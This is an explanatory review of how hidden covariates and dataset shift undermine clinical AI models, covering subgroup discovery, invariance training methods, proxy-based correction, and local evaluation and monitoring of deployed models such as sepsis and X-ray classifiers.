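Adding data from under-represented groups is an obvious but unpredictable remedy. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but usually lowered it for patients whose race was recorded as "Other". Across the hospitals, raising a racial group's share of the training data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. Each test used only 400 patients, so some of these changes may be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

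### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

All of these tests need someone to name the groups. *Subgroup discovery* looks for them automatically. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, applied it to a network that detects enlarged hearts in CheXpert. They divided 223,228 X-rays into 178,684 for training, 22,263 for validation and 22,281 for testing. The method works as follows:

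1. **Describe each image.** The pre-trained model CLIP turns the X-ray into a list of numbers. The researchers add the network's own predicted probability of an enlarged heart.
2. **Form the groups.** An algorithm sorts the validation images into 15 groups with similar descriptions and similar predictions. A setting controls how much weight the predictions get.
3. **Test the groups.** The researchers assign each test image to a group and compare the network's performance in that group with its performance on all the other images.
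4. **Describe the groups.** They check which recorded attributes, such as age or the direction of the X-ray, are unusually common in each group.

The second step doesn't use the true diagnoses, so a hospital could assign new patients to groups before it knows their outcomes. It still needs the diagnoses to measure the errors.

In a preliminary check, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each appeared on 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others. The method correctly separated the images by whether they had neither mark, either one, or both. This was a fairly easy test, because the network relied heavily on the marks.

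On the real X-rays, the discovered groups differed much more than the recorded ones. The last row of the table leaves out the three discovered groups in which the network made unusually many positive predictions.

| Groups | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 recorded groups | 0.80–0.94 | 0.39–0.60 | 0.82–0.88 |
| All 15 discovered groups | 0.61–0.92 | 0.10–0.98 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 12 of the discovered groups | 0.83–0.92 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.77–0.89 |

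(The paper's figures vary slightly. The abstract gives 0.90 as the highest accuracy in a discovered group, and a detailed table gives 0.95 as the highest accuracy in a recorded one.)

### How much the discovered gaps prove

The low accuracy of 0.61 comes from a single group, A5. The network's sensitivity there was 0.98 and its specificity was 0.02, which means it classified almost every image as showing an enlarged heart. These figures are less serious than they seem because the method grouped these images partly for their similar, high scores. Any group of images that all score above the threshold will have high sensitivity and low specificity.

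About 61% of the patients in A5 had an enlarged heart. If the network had given every patient in the group a probability of 0.61, it would have been perfectly calibrated and still had an accuracy of 0.61. The group's AUC of 0.67 was low, and this was the only significant difference in AUC in the study, but it is also hard to interpret because images with similar scores are difficult to rank.

Without the three groups with many positive predictions, the discovered groups differ less in accuracy than the recorded groups. Their sensitivities still vary widely, but this also partly reflects the scores, since a group with mostly low scores will have low sensitivity. Comparing predicted with actual risk within each group would show whether the network misjudges those patients.

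Chance is a smaller problem. Testing 15 groups on four measures means 60 comparisons, and about three would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no group really differed. Bissoto and colleagues therefore applied a stricter standard and tested the groups on images that weren't used to form them. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups. Most of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that they are failures of the network.

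The groups can also be hard to describe. The researchers listed at least part of the explanation as unknown for seven of the 15. Two groups were both described as support devices plus something unknown, but their sensitivities were 0.39 and 0.15. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the performance gaps were similar but the descriptions changed. Four of the new groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before.

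Even a clear description of a group can mislead readers about why the network performs poorly on it. The network detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in one group, which consisted largely of men with a high body mass index. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics for manual review. But neither characteristic alone explains the low figure, since the network detected 47% of enlarged hearts among all patients with a body mass index above 40 and 48% among all men, about the same as in the whole test set.

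Discovery is more convincing when it leads to a feature people can check. Olesen and colleagues used a similar method on atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and noticed wires from heart monitors in many images. They then looked for wires in 100 images from each of four groups. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the group with the worst predictions and 10% of the group with the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the pattern reversed, with wires in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best.

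We would expect this if the network uses the wires as a sign of disease. The researchers were not radiologists, and sicker patients are more likely to be on a monitor, so the wires may partly be a proxy for something else. But other researchers can now label the wires in new images and test the idea directly, as Olesen and colleagues did with drains.

### How rarely developers report results by group

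Buyers usually can't run these comparisons from published information. A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues covered 692 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between 1995 and 2023. Almarie and colleagues summarise its findings: only 3.6% of the devices came with information on the race or ethnicity of the patients in their tests, and under 1% with socioeconomic information. Bissoto and colleagues add that under 19% came with information on age subgroups.

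Reporting has since improved from a low level. Almarie and colleagues examined the public summaries of all 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 26 (15.5%) reported race or ethnicity and 73 (43.5%) reported sex. Only 49 (29.2%) reported both sensitivity and specificity, even for patients as a whole.

The percentages depend on what reviewers count. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites the 2024 review as finding no demographic data for 77.9% of devices, while *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* puts the share at 95.5%. The second study notes that public summaries may omit information that companies gave the FDA, so a missing figure doesn't prove that nobody ran the test.

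Even a summary that lists the patients' race or age may not show how well the device worked for each group. Walston and colleagues looked for such results in 545 published studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Most of the studies (392) gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also gave the product's performance for those groups. Just eight studies gave both for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report performance by group.

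## Can training remove dependence on hidden covariates?

When a clue works at one hospital and fails at the next, an obvious remedy is to train a model that doesn't use it. Developers often have data from several hospitals, states or years, which researchers call *environments*. *Invariance methods* are designed to keep only the relationships that hold in every training environment. For example, if pneumonia causes the same shadow at every hospital but its link to the type of scanner varies, the shadow is probably the safer clue at a new hospital.

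Invariance methods work in theory if the important relationships are the same everywhere and the data contain the variables involved. A hidden confounder can break both conditions, and on real data these methods have rarely done better than ordinary training.

### Four training objectives

Let Rₑ be a model's average error in environment e. Ordinary training and three well-known alternatives have these goals:

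- **Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or ordinary training:** minimise the sum of the Rₑ.
- **Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO):** minimise the largest Rₑ.
- **Variance risk extrapolation (VREx):** minimise the sum of the Rₑ plus β times their variance, where the developer chooses β.
- **Invariant risk minimisation (IRM):** minimise the sum of the Rₑ, but only use features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment.

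Suppose one model has an error of 0.10 at the first hospital and 0.30 at the second, while another has errors of 0.22 and 0.24, respectively. ERM selects the first model because the sum of its errors is smaller. Group DRO selects the second because its worst error is smaller. VREx also selects the second if β is above about 6.

IRM compares how features relate to the outcome in each setting, not the error rates. In the earlier frailty example, patients with a faint patch on their X-ray had a 74% chance of pneumonia at one hospital and 26% at another. No single classifier could make the best use of the patch at both hospitals, so IRM would have to discard it.

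### Results on standard benchmarks

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many such methods on image datasets and found that carefully tuned ERM had the best average performance. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several later studies with the same finding. In a typical comparison, reported in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024), ERM and group DRO both averaged 60.6% accuracy across four styles of picture, from clip art to photographs, while VREx averaged 59.5% and IRM 58.0%.

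Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, still describe ERM as often better than invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the training data usually don't reveal which relationships are invariant, and that even when the data do, those relationships alone may predict poorly in a particular population.

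In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to recognise actions, diagnose faulty motors and judge sentiment from combinations of video, sound and other signals. They call the gains of eight specialised methods over ERM "marginal", but their benchmark results are slightly more encouraging. For motor faults, the best method had an accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. JAT, which trains networks to remove information about which environment a case came from, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that used several training environments, by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points.

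Still, no method was consistently best, and networks trained on the target population itself did far better (99.9% for motor faults). The benchmark also didn't include IRM, VREx or group DRO.

Invariance methods should help most when the shortcut is strong. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes tests with artificial shortcuts in clinical data. The specialised methods clearly beat ERM only when the shortcut was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the shortcut reversed. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained on data without the shortcut.

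### Using only the causes of the outcome

Another approach is to choose stable variables by hand. A disease's causes should still cause it elsewhere, so a model that uses only causes might transfer better. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, benefits and politics.

They sorted the variables in each task using published research. Of the 25 variables in the diabetes task, for example, they counted four as clear causes, including education and former smoking. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" variables also included obesity and current smoking. They classed six others, such as high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

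In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on the source population and on a new one. Models that used only clear causes of the outcome were no more stable, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks that included known effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new population.

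These results don't contradict the theory, which guarantees only that a causal model has the smallest worst-case error. The theory also assumes that the data include every direct cause and that these causes keep affecting the outcome in the same way. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that models using only the causes did best only after a strong shift. Under covariate shift, the best model that uses all the variables in the original setting is also the best one in the new setting.

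Other research suggests that causal methods can help with two medical tasks. One is predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's computer system, which can change how staff record patients.

### Simpson's paradox and hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues attribute such results to hidden confounding. In their simulation, the outcome rises with an input x in every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls, a reversal known as *Simpson's paradox*. Models trained with IRM, VREx and group DRO also learned the wrong direction.

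An invented example shows how this happens. Hospital A treats three mildly ill patients with doses of 1, 2 and 3 units of a drug, and their health scores are 7, 8 and 9. Hospital B treats three severely ill patients with 4, 5 and 6 units, and their scores are 4, 5 and 6. Nobody recorded severity, the confounder. Within each hospital, scores rise by one point per unit. But the straight line that best fits all six patients falls by 0.54 points per unit, because the sicker patients got the higher doses.

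A model can avoid this mistake if it also receives the average dose at each hospital. The following rule then fits all six patients exactly:

score = dose − 2 × hospital's average dose + 10

In their simulation, Reddy and colleagues similarly gave the model summary statistics of x, such as its mean, for each environment, and the model recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy for the confounder reduced the error further.

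### Why invariance alone is not enough

To generalise from this example, Reddy and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let Y be the outcome, Ŷ the prediction, E the environment and φ the features that the model computes from its inputs. Then

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ) + ½[I(φ;E) − I(φ;E|Y)] + ½[I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ)]

The left side measures how much the prediction reveals about the outcome. On the right, the first term measures how much the features reveal about the outcome *within* an environment. The second measures the useful information in the features that the prediction leaves out. The terms in brackets measure how features and outcomes vary between environments.

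Invariance methods mainly reduce terms in the brackets. For example, IRM tends to reduce I(φ;E|Y), which measures how much the features differ between environments among cases with the same outcome. But this can also reduce the first term. The faint patch on the X-ray is useful at both hospitals once we know how many patients at each are frail, and a method that discards the patch loses that information.

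Reddy and colleagues also prove that the brackets cancel when a hidden confounder affects both inputs and outcome, and either the inputs cause the outcome or the reverse. Only the first two terms would then matter, so developers should aim for accuracy within each environment. But the proof covers only the special case where both brackets are zero, because the two are always equal and the proof requires one to be at least zero and the other at most zero. In the dose example, with the dose itself as the feature, each bracket is 1 bit, so the proof does not apply.

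When a confounder shifts, no single rule based on the inputs can be right everywhere, so the basic argument against relying on invariance holds without this theorem.

### Evidence from real data

Reddy and colleagues then compared five methods on tabular datasets. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the plain neural network both use ERM. The researchers first averaged the results over random settings on eight datasets and later tuned three methods on five datasets.

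| Method | Source accuracy, random settings | New population, random settings | Source accuracy, tuned | New population, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2% | 77.0% | – | – |
| Neural network | 83.6% | 73.3% | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% | 82.5% | 79.6% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 65.5% |
| VREx | 59.7% | 63.1% | – | – |

The gap between tuned group DRO and the plain network comes mostly from the hospital readmissions dataset, where group DRO was 4.2 points worse in the new population. On the other four datasets, the difference was at most 1.3 points. IRM's average is low partly because its training was unstable. On the diabetes data, its accuracy averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs.

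These data also qualify the advice to use every variable. Adding the arguably causal variables to the clear causes raised XGBoost's accuracy in new populations from 69.9% to 76.7%, but adding all the rest raised it only to 77.0%. Adding the rest slightly lowered accuracy for three of the five methods.

The evidence that hidden confounding is responsible is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated I(Y;E|X), the amount of concept shift, at between 1.9 and 2.1 for seven of the eight datasets. A yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information, so these estimates can't be right. Even a correct estimate wouldn't identify the cause, because states with different rules for food stamps would show concept shift without any hidden confounder.

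### When information about the site helps

In these tabular tasks, extra variables usually helped in new populations. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, information about the hospital raised the internal score but not the score in Indiana. The results probably differ because of how well the extra information predicts the outcome elsewhere. A household's income predicts its need for food stamps in a similar way in most states, but the metal token on a Mount Sinai X-ray doesn't help predict pneumonia in Indiana.

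*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that ERM does well on many popular benchmarks because their test data contain no harmful changes in shortcuts. If so, those results don't show that ERM is safe when a shortcut does change.

The dose example can produce either result. Suppose two new hospitals both give doses of 7, 8 and 9 units. Hospital C does so because its patients are even sicker than those at B. Hospital D's patients are only mildly ill, but its doctors favour high doses.

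| New hospital | True scores | Predictions from dose alone | Predictions from dose and hospital average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 4.6, 4.1, 3.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| D | 13, 14, 15 | 4.6, 4.1, 3.5 | 1, 2, 3 |

The hospital's average dose helps at C because it still tracks severity there. At D it no longer does, and the predictions are 12 points too low, worse than those from the dose alone. Since the doses at C and D are identical, no training method could predict correctly for both without further information.

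### Proxies for the hidden variable

Proxy methods try to supply this information by measuring something that depends on the confounder. In the frailty example, suppose staff note that a patient could not stand for 80% of frail patients and 10% of others. Two source hospitals provide data on patients with the faint patch. At the first, 73% of them have the note and 74% have pneumonia. At the second, the figures are 45% and 50%. The line through these two points is

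pneumonia rate = 0.114 + 0.857 × share of patients with the note

At a new hospital where 10% of these patients are frail, 17% would have the note. The line correctly gives a pneumonia rate of 26%, although nobody there recorded frailty or outcomes.

This calculation depends on several assumptions, which Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*:

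- **Fixed mechanisms.** Among people with the same value of the confounder, the inputs, the outcome and the proxy must behave the same way in every population. If staff at the new hospital wrote the note for half of these patients as a precaution, the line would predict a rate of 54% instead of 26%.
- **Different source populations.** If both source hospitals had the same share of frail patients, their data would give a single point, and many lines could pass through it.
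- **An informative proxy.** The proxy must distinguish the values of the confounder that matter for the outcome.

Earlier methods required the proxy to distinguish all values of the confounder. Rahiminasab and colleagues relax this by grouping values that produce the same pattern in the proxy. Their method needs at least as many sufficiently different source populations as there are groups. It might group a frail patient with a healthy patient who has a broken leg, because both are equally likely to have the note. But if the new hospital sees many more broken legs, the share of notes will rise without a matching rise in pneumonia. Nobody can test directly for this problem, because the groups are hidden.

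The confounder's values usually also have to overlap between populations. Reddy and colleagues describe a method by Prashant and colleagues that requires every confounder value in the target population to occur in the training data. If the new hospital treats people with weakened immune systems and the source hospitals had none, the training data can't show how such patients differ. In simulations, Reddy and colleagues found that proxies could help even with little overlap, though the models did better with more overlap.

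Rahiminasab and colleagues also developed a procedure for choosing which cases to show an expert when proxies are expensive to collect. It had smaller errors than earlier methods, but it was tested only on synthetic and partly synthetic data, so the results don't show how often the assumptions hold in practice.

### Balancing prevalence and harmonising images

A simpler method is to make the disease equally common in the training data from every hospital, so that recognising the hospital no longer helps a model predict the disease. Compton and colleagues did this for pairs of X-ray collections by removing disease-free images from the hospital where the disease was rarer. As before, they measured accuracy for the worst-off group.

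Balancing raised this accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a second hospital's data had lowered it, but training on the balanced pair beat training on one hospital alone in only 33 of them. Balancing lowered accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital had helped, probably because it removed data. When the researchers kept the amount of data fixed, the share of settings with a loss in accuracy fell from 27% to 16%.

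Balancing also leaves the hospital useful as a clue. Suppose one hospital's scanner sometimes produces a shadow that looks like pneumonia. Even if pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, a shadow is weaker evidence of pneumonia at the hospital with that scanner, so recognising the hospital still helps the model.

Compton and colleagues tested their models only at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The most direct evidence about a new hospital still comes from the balanced network in the experiment by Zech and colleagues, and that network's advantage in Indiana was uncertain.

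Harmonisation instead means trying to make images from different sources look alike. Simple versions don't hide the source. Compton and colleagues resized all their X-rays to the same dimensions and rescaled the pixel values in the same way, but every disease network's features still identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from that network's training data. Bender and colleagues had the same problem after removing visible artefacts from photoacoustic images.

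However, a diagnosis does not have to depend on the source, and harmonisation may still be the right fix when equipment causes the shift, as in Butler and colleagues' hypothetical sepsis case.

### Choosing between models with a few local labels

Since the best method depends on the new population, developers can train several models and let the new hospital choose among them. Kostin and colleagues give the example of two models for skin cancer. One uses only causes of the disease, and the other also uses a symptom that may look different in the new population. If the symptom looks the same, the second model is probably better.

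For linear models, they proved roughly how many labelled cases from the new population this choice requires. With M candidate models, the number grows in proportion to

log M / Δ

where Δ is the difference in squared error between the best model and the next best in the new population. Halving the difference therefore doubles the number of labels. With fewer labels, no procedure can reliably choose the better model, even with unlimited source data. Simply picking the model with the lowest error on the labelled cases may take many more, in proportion to 1/Δ².

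Large shifts tend to create large differences in performance between models, so a small sample may be enough to reject a model that fails badly. If the difference is tiny, choosing the wrong model does little harm. In either case, the hospital needs other labelled patients to measure how well the chosen model works, because its score on the first sample may be partly luck.

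## What should evaluation include before and after deployment?

A hidden covariate can escape any single test, so evaluators need to combine several. The six steps below start with the cheapest.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the population and the decision | A score that describes a different task | Any fault in the model itself |
| 2. List how people collected the cases, labels and images | Positive and negative cases from different sources, or labels with different meanings | Differences that nobody wrote down |
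| 3. Predict the outcome from site and process variables alone | A shortcut available in the data | Whether the model uses it, and shortcuts through unrecorded variables |
| 4. Hold out whole sites | Reliance on clues peculiar to the training sites | Clues that work at every tested site but not at the next one |
| 5. Run the model silently on local patients and label them | Poor performance at this hospital, whatever the cause | Failures in small groups, and later changes |
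| 6. Monitor the model in use | Later changes | Small or recent drops, and errors in patients whose outcome nobody checks |

### Before the model reaches the hospital

The statement in step 1 should be specific enough to rule out a test that overstates the model's performance. "Detects sepsis" is too vague because it doesn't specify which patients count, when the prediction takes place or what happens next, as "flags emergency patients for a blood culture before a doctor has ordered one" does. In Michigan, Epic's first sepsis model had an AUC of 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, but its AUC for early warning, measured before the first blood culture, was 0.53.

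For step 2, evaluators record which patients were eligible at each source, what equipment took the images, and who assigned the labels and by what rule. Such a record can reveal problems like those in a recent competition. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 teams built models to find early neoplasia (cancer, or abnormal growth that can become cancer) in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The public training images came from two Dutch centres, and the organisers' hidden test images came from 12 centres. Anonymisation had left compression marks on some of the training images but on none of the test images. One team had an AUC of 0.99 in its own tests but did much worse on the hidden images. It suspected that public collections it had used for pretraining contained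 some of the competition's images, but it couldn't identify the duplicates.

The baseline in step 3 is a simple model that uses variables such as site, scanner, department and date, but not the image. In the hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues, such a model had an AUC of 0.89, while the image model had 0.78. A high baseline AUC is a reason to compare patients within the same site and department, where differences in those two variables can no longer help the model's predictions.

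Step 4 requires developers to keep every case from a site out of training and tuning, because random splits can be very misleading. One team in the Barrett's competition split the two centres' images into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. Its AUC averaged 0.946 in these tests but was 0.771 on a separate development set. Another team trained on one of the two centres and tested on the other. This is a better guide to performance at a new centre, but it gives only one result. With more sites, developers can hold out each in turn and report every score, since the spread matters more to a new hospital than the average.

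### Running the model silently

A model can pass all these tests and still fail at another hospital. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. A system for diagnosing cataracts was over 98% accurate in a pilot study but under 89% accurate in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. A model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital that serves poorer patients.

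They suggest that hospitals first run a model silently, without showing its output to clinicians. Visible predictions can change the outcomes they predict. If an alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alarm counts as false. Alarms can also prompt doctors to look harder for the disease in flagged patients, as may have happened with the delirium model. A silent run avoids both problems and tests the model on the hospital's live data, which may arrive later or use different units than the research data.

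An evaluation that hides the model's predictions from clinicians can't show how they will respond to them. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms seemed to help radiologists in early studies, but Finlayson and colleagues cite later analyses in which radiologists performed worse with it, possibly because they relied on it too much. A hospital would need a further study in which clinicians see the predictions to learn how they respond.

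Few products have this kind of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) cites a count of 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024 and for which documents were available. Developers had tested 208 of them (29%) clinically and only 33 (5%) prospectively, on patients who arrived after the study began.

### How many patients a local test requires

Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of s and wants a 95% confidence interval that extends d on either side. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is roughly

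n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 140 patients who have the disease (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025). If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital must label about 14,000 unselected patients to find that many.

The pneumonia study had only 39 positive X-rays from Indiana, so the interval for the Mount Sinai network's AUC there was wide (0.674 to 0.838). A model that detected 35 of the 39 cases would have a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval from about 76% to 96%. A hospital might accept a model with 96% sensitivity but refuse one with 76%. Halving the width of this interval would take about four times as many cases, or more than 15,000 X-rays at Indiana's prevalence.

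The formula counts independent patients. Ten images of the same patient provide less information than one image each of ten patients, so a large number of images can give a false sense of precision.

### Enriched samples and how to correct them

Evaluators can save work by including more positive cases than they would find by chance. This doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity if the chosen cases are typical, but it inflates precision, the share of flagged cases that have the disease. To correct precision, evaluators insert the real prevalence π:

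precision = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

where s is the sensitivity and c the specificity.

In the Barrett's competition, the hidden test set had 3,232 images with neoplasia and 23,176 without, so 12% were positive. The organisers expected about one positive per 100 negatives in routine practice. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a precision of 56% on the test set, but only 8% at that ratio.

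Jaspers and colleagues made the correction by resampling. They kept all the negative images, drew enough positive ones to reach the 100:1 ratio, calculated the scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. The competition's main measure was precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the positives. For the team whose AUC fell to 0.771, this precision was 1.1% on the development set. Flagging every image would give 1.0% at that ratio, so the model was almost useless at this threshold, which cannot be seen from the AUC alone.

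Resampling corrects the number of positive cases but doesn't change what kind of cases they are. If the positive images came mostly from specialists who photograph lesions unusually well, sensitivity would be lower in ordinary clinics than in the test. The organisers also resampled images rather than patients, so their intervals may be too narrow.

Another design is to label every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and 90 of those have the disease. The hospital then labels 1,000 of the 9,000 unflagged patients and finds one more case. Each patient in this sample represents nine unflagged patients, so the model missed an estimated 9 cases and its estimated sensitivity is 90/99, or 91%. The hospital labelled 2,000 patients instead of 10,000, but the sensitivity estimate depends heavily on chance. It would have been 83% if the sample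 had contained two cases, and 100% if it had contained none. Enrichment greatly reduces the labelling needed to estimate precision, but it helps much less with sensitivity because missed cases are still rare among the unflagged patients.

### When doctors decide who gets tested

Hospitals often know the outcome only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, and because of it even local data can give the wrong answer. In this invented example, the model makes far more mistakes on patients with mild symptoms, whom doctors rarely test:

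| | Obvious symptoms | Mild symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Patients tested | 450 | 50 |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 30% |

The error rate is 7.5% among the 500 tested patients but 17.5% among all 1,000. Labelling more patients in the same way would make the 7.5% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 17.5%.

*Beyond the Training Distribution*, a paper from June 2026, combines this problem with covariate shift. The quantity it estimates is the *target risk*, the average loss of a fixed model f over all patients in the target population:

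target risk = Eₜ[L], where L = ℓ(f(x), y)

The loss ℓ can be any measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The evaluator has inputs from both populations but outcomes only for the tested source patients. The target risk can then be written as

target risk = average over source patients of [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] × [D / π(x)] × L

D is 1 if a patient was tested and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is now the chance that a patient with inputs x gets tested. The ratio pₜ(x) / pₛ(x) is the usual weight for covariate shift. Dividing by π(x) makes each tested patient also represent similar untested patients.

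Suppose the model in the example moves to a hospital where 80% of patients have mild symptoms. Each of the 22.5 expected errors among tested patients with obvious symptoms gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.9, and each of the 15 among those with mild symptoms gets a weight of 1.6 / 0.1. The weighted total is 10 + 240 = 250 errors per 1,000 patients, or 25%, which is the correct error rate.

This depends on four assumptions:

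- **No hidden reasons for testing.** Among source patients with the same inputs, whether a doctor orders the test is unrelated to the outcome.
- **Covariate shift.** P(y|x) is the same in both populations.
- **Some chance of a test.** Doctors test at least a few patients of every kind.
- **Overlap.** No kind of patient is vastly more common in the target than in the source.

Even if all four hold, the weighted average can be unstable. In the example, 15 errors account for 24 of the 25 percentage points. The paper therefore adds a second model that predicts the loss from a patient's inputs. The evaluator averages these predicted losses over the target patients, then uses the weighted source patients only to correct the second model's mistakes. Errors in the weights and in the predicted losses then bias the estimate much less, because the remaining bias depends on the product of the two.

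The researchers tested the method on American intensive-care records, with one source hospital and three target hospitals whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so they would know the true answer, and made labels scarcer for older patients, who were at higher risk. The method had the least bias at all three targets. Its typical error was also among the lowest, but correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for selective labels did about as well at another.

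The next analysis used real laboratory results, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. For some of these outcomes, the simpler methods gave clearly lower error estimates than the new one. Nobody knows which estimates were right, because the untested patients had no results.

In further simulations, an unrecorded variable influenced both the testing and the outcome. Every method became biased, and the bias grew with the variable's influence. This is common in medicine, where a doctor may order a test because a patient looks unwell in a way that nobody records. If the test is safe and cheap, a hospital can avoid the problem by testing a random sample of all patients.

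### Monitoring after deployment

The most reliable way to monitor the model is to keep labelling a random sample of new patients and compare the results with those from the silent run. Staff can also track the model's inputs and the share of patients it flags. These figures are available sooner, but staff can use them only as a sign that more labels may be needed.

Monitoring has the same sample-size problem as the first local test. A hospital that finds 12 positive cases a month has 36 after a quarter, slightly fewer than in Indiana, so it will notice only a large fall in sensitivity. Checking more often also causes more false alarms.

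A hospital should therefore decide in advance which results would lead it to investigate the model and which would lead it to switch the model off. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, similarly advises buyers to agree on how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

### Separating a data fault from a change in patients

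When a model's inputs change, the cause may be a change in the patients or in the system that records their data. A change in the patients may require recalibrating or retraining the model. A recording fault needs repair, because a model retrained on faulty data would learn the fault.

Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care whose accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital changed its data management software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers restored the model's performance by changing how they prepared its inputs.

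*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) shows how misdiagnosing a shift can make a performance estimate inaccurate. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because the software fails to match users to their listening records and fills in zeros.

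The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision on a scale from 0 to 1. When people really listened less, reweighting the old users to match the new ones gave an average error of 0.01, while treating the change as a recording fault gave 0.41. When a recording fault filled in zeros for half the users, reweighting was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

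Their method reproduces both kinds of change on old cases with known outcomes:

1. **Log the processing.** For each case, the system records details such as whether two tables matched, how old the data were and which software version ran.
2. **Reproduce the fault.** If age is now missing for 60% of cases, delete it from 60% of the old cases and fill the gaps the way the live system does.
3. **Reproduce the new population.** Reweight the old cases to match the new ones, using only variables that the fault did not affect.
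4. **Score the model.** Run it on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.
5. **Estimate the value of a repair.** Repeat the test without one of the faults. The difference in score is the expected gain from fixing it.

Across 12 benchmark datasets with missing values, this method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for no adjustment. However, assuming no change worked slightly better for estimating the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values.

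The estimates can also help staff decide what to repair. In a simulated 12-week run of the subscription model, a failed match between tables affected many users in week 6, but fixing it would have gained little. In week 12, replacing outdated listening data would even have lowered the F1 score.

The faults in these experiments were artificial, and in the main tests the researchers specified which ones were present. When they left some unspecified, the errors grew. The method also missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the share of people leaving nearly doubled for unknown reasons. A shift in a hidden confounder could go unnoticed in the same way, because reweighting assumes that cases with the same values of the unaffected variables still have the same mix of other inputs and outcomes.

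### What clinicians can report

Clinicians may notice a change that no database records. Finlayson and colleagues propose that each hospital set up a committee, with expertise in both the AI system and its clinical use, and a simple way for frontline staff to alert it. They list changes that staff should look out for:

- **Technology.** A new scanner, laboratory test or record template can change the inputs. When American insurers moved to a new set of diagnosis codes, the recorded prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories shifted at once by more than 20%.
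- **Patients and setting.** A model may make less sense in an outpatient clinic than on a ward, or start to overestimate risk after a new treatment becomes common.
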